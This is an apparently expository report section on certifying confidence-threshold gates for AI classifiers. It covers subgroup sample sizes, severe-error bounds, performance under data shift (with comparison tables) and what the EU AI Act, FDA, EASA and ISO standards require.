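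A low error rate on accepted cases is little use if the gate accepts almost none. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, therefore simultaneously bound the average loss on accepted cases, coverage, and the net value of acting after subtracting a penalty for abstentions. Their procedure searches a fixed grid of settings and reports failure if none meets both the loss limit and the minimum coverage. It guaranteed higher coverage than a simpler method on one image-segmentation data set but did worse on another. The guarantee assumes that the cases in use come from the same population as the test cases.

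### Rare groups, serious errors and other thresholds

A bound on the overall error rate, like a low ECE, can hide a group for which the gate is dangerous. If a clinic supplies 2% of the accepted cases, the gate could be wrong on half of them and still have an overall error rate of 1%. A random sample would need about 15,000 accepted cases to include 299 from that clinic.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many accepted cases are needed to guarantee a classifier's error rate separately for each of many groups. The limit on the error rate is 10%, with a 5% chance allowed that any guarantee is false. If the true rate is 5%, a single group needs 179 accepted cases for an 80% chance of passing, while fifty groups need 450 each. If the true rate is 9%, the fifty groups need 13,407 each. The number of cases needed depends much less on the number of groups than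 on how far the true rate is below the limit.

Merging small groups makes the test easier to pass, but the merged group may mean nothing to the people who rely on the result. Priye and colleagues tested this on requests to a voice assistant, sorted into 18 scenarios. When they allowed merging only within a scenario, coverage fell by 17 to 25 percentage points, and on average fewer than six scenarios received any guarantee.

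Counting errors gives minor and severe ones the same weight. The tester can run a separate test for the worst errors. In the study of ChestLink, the system missed a critical abnormality in one of the 130 X-rays it would have reported alone, which gives a 95% upper bound of 3.6% on the rate of such misses. The tester can also give each error a loss between 0 and 1. The exact binomial method doesn't apply to these losses, but Zhou and Wang describe a bound that does. In their tests on ordinary errors, it was close to the exact bound.

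If costs change and the threshold moves, the operator has to repeat the test. *Learn then Test* partly solves this because its guarantee covers every threshold that passed. The operator may switch between those thresholds without another test, but has to collect new cases before using a looser one.

### When the cases change

A test result can remain valid after some changes in the data but not others, and neither the Brier score nor ECE reliably distinguishes the two kinds of change. Suppose Model C, which handles an easy group and a hard group of cases, starts to receive more hard cases, so the easy group falls from 60% to 30% of cases. Or suppose the groups keep their sizes, but accuracy on the easy group falls from 0.99 to 0.93 while the model's reported confidence stays at 0.97.

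| | Original cases | More hard cases | Easy cases become harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.079 | 0.130 | 0.112 |
| ECE | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.038 |
| Coverage at 0.95 | 60% | 30% | 60% |
| Accepted-case error rate | 1% | 1% | 7% |
| Gate cost | 0.026 | 0.038 | 0.062 |

The Brier score worsens more under the first change, which doesn't affect the error rate on accepted cases, than under the second, which makes the gate worse than never acting. ECE ranks the two changes correctly here, but by only 0.007.

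In the best-known early study of confidence under changed data, Ovadia and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on increasingly corrupted pictures. Brier score and ECE both got worse as the corruption increased, and good calibration on ordinary images didn't guarantee good calibration on corrupted ones. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, summarises the study's main comparison as showing that recalibration after training fell short, while ensembles of networks held up better.

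Saeed and colleagues recently studied ECE and accepted-case error together. They fine-tuned two language models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, to choose among listed options. They trained each model three times and tested every run on nine kinds of changed data, such as unfamiliar subjects or an extra, misleading option, for a total of 27 tests per model. They used *Learn then Test* to set thresholds for a 10% error limit, using familiar data and two other kinds of changed data. One gate used the model's highest probability as its confidence, and the other used a score trained to predict errors from several signals, including the number of options.

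| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, familiar data | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| ECE, changed data | 0.087 | 0.078 |
| Highest probability: accepted-case error rate | 16.0% | 7.7% |
| Highest probability: tests above the limit | 15 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
| Trained score: accepted-case error rate | 6.4% | 4.8% |
| Trained score: tests above the limit | 5 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The two models had similar ECEs on changed data, but with the highest-probability gate the smaller one broke the limit three times as often. The 27 tests reuse the same questions, so these counts are rough. For the smaller model, the two gates had nearly the same area under the risk-coverage curve, 0.229 and 0.228, so they ordered the cases within each test about equally well. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one threshold on the highest probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options.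 On two of the unfamiliar subjects, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have produced a useful gate.

Zhou and Wang show that the change in the data, rather than a faulty bound, causes such failures. In simulations with six groups of cases, valid rules exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials when the sample used to set the threshold and the test sample both included all six groups. When they set the threshold on three groups and tested on the other three, the same rules exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials. Using the strictest threshold required by any known group nearly eliminated the failures at a 10% limit, but cut coverage from 62% to 2%.

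They found the same pattern in a detector of AI-generated images. With a 20% limit, the gate never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It failed in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

Ortiz's results favour the gate more than Ortiz's conclusion does. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 questions about videos, first from up to 18 frames and then from six. At a confidence threshold of 0.71, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, while the error rate on accepted cases barely changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. Ortiz calls the model overconfident because its average stated confidence fell by only 3% when it lost two thirds of the frames. But calibration requires confidence to follow accuracy, not the number of frames. Accuracy on all answered questions fell by only about four percentage points, and average confidence by about three. The accepted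 samples were small, though, so a 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 14% in both conditions.

Operators can detect some changes without labels. In tests, Saeed and colleagues detected 95% to 99% of changes in how common each answer was by comparing the mix of predicted answers with the usual mix. A fall in accuracy on cases that look the same as before is much harder to detect. When Priye and colleagues simulated such a fall affecting 2.5% of cases, their monitoring detected it within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of trials.

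Once the operator knows what has changed, repairing the gate usually reduces coverage. In another experiment by Priye and colleagues, requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of traffic, and accuracy on accepted cases fell to 75%, below the 90% target. Reweighting the old test data to match the new mix raised accuracy to 94% but reduced coverage to 46%. When the relation between inputs and correct answers had changed, reweighting couldn't help and the operator needed new labels.

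Fresh labels can't fix a score that no longer helps separate safe cases from unsafe ones. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies software that decides which possible power-grid equipment failures engineers can skip checking. Under heavy load on one test grid, the software gave a safe score to 97% of a set of failures that would all have caused overloads. Even with a threshold that adapted to new results, about half of the skipped cases were unsafe. The paper recommends auditing a fresh sample from current conditions before relying on the software.

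### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on AI devices, the European aviation regulator's guidance on machine learning and the main ISO/IEC standards do not require a Brier score or ECE, and they set no numerical limit on accepted-case error.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy level and the metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't name a metric. Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. A gate test with a threshold and error limit fixed beforehand could fit that description, and so could a limit on the Brier score.

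In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks manufacturers for performance estimates with confidence intervals and for results in relevant subgroups. The FDA's regulation for automated retinal screening, which it wrote when it authorized IDx-DR, requires clinical testing to evaluate sensitivity, specificity, and positive and negative predictive value. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease, so 1 minus this value is the accepted-case error rate of a gate that clears patients. The regulation sets no minimum value.

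The European Union Aviation Safety Agency comes closest to asking for a bound. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the agency asks applicants for quantified guarantees of how well a model will perform on unseen data. It leaves the choice of metric and the required level to the applicant and the safety assessment.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI but doesn't prescribe performance measures. ISO/IEC TS 4213, from 2022, describes measures for assessing classifiers, such as accuracy, precision, recall and the AUC, but doesn't set minimum scores. An organisation can follow both documents without testing its gate at the threshold it uses.
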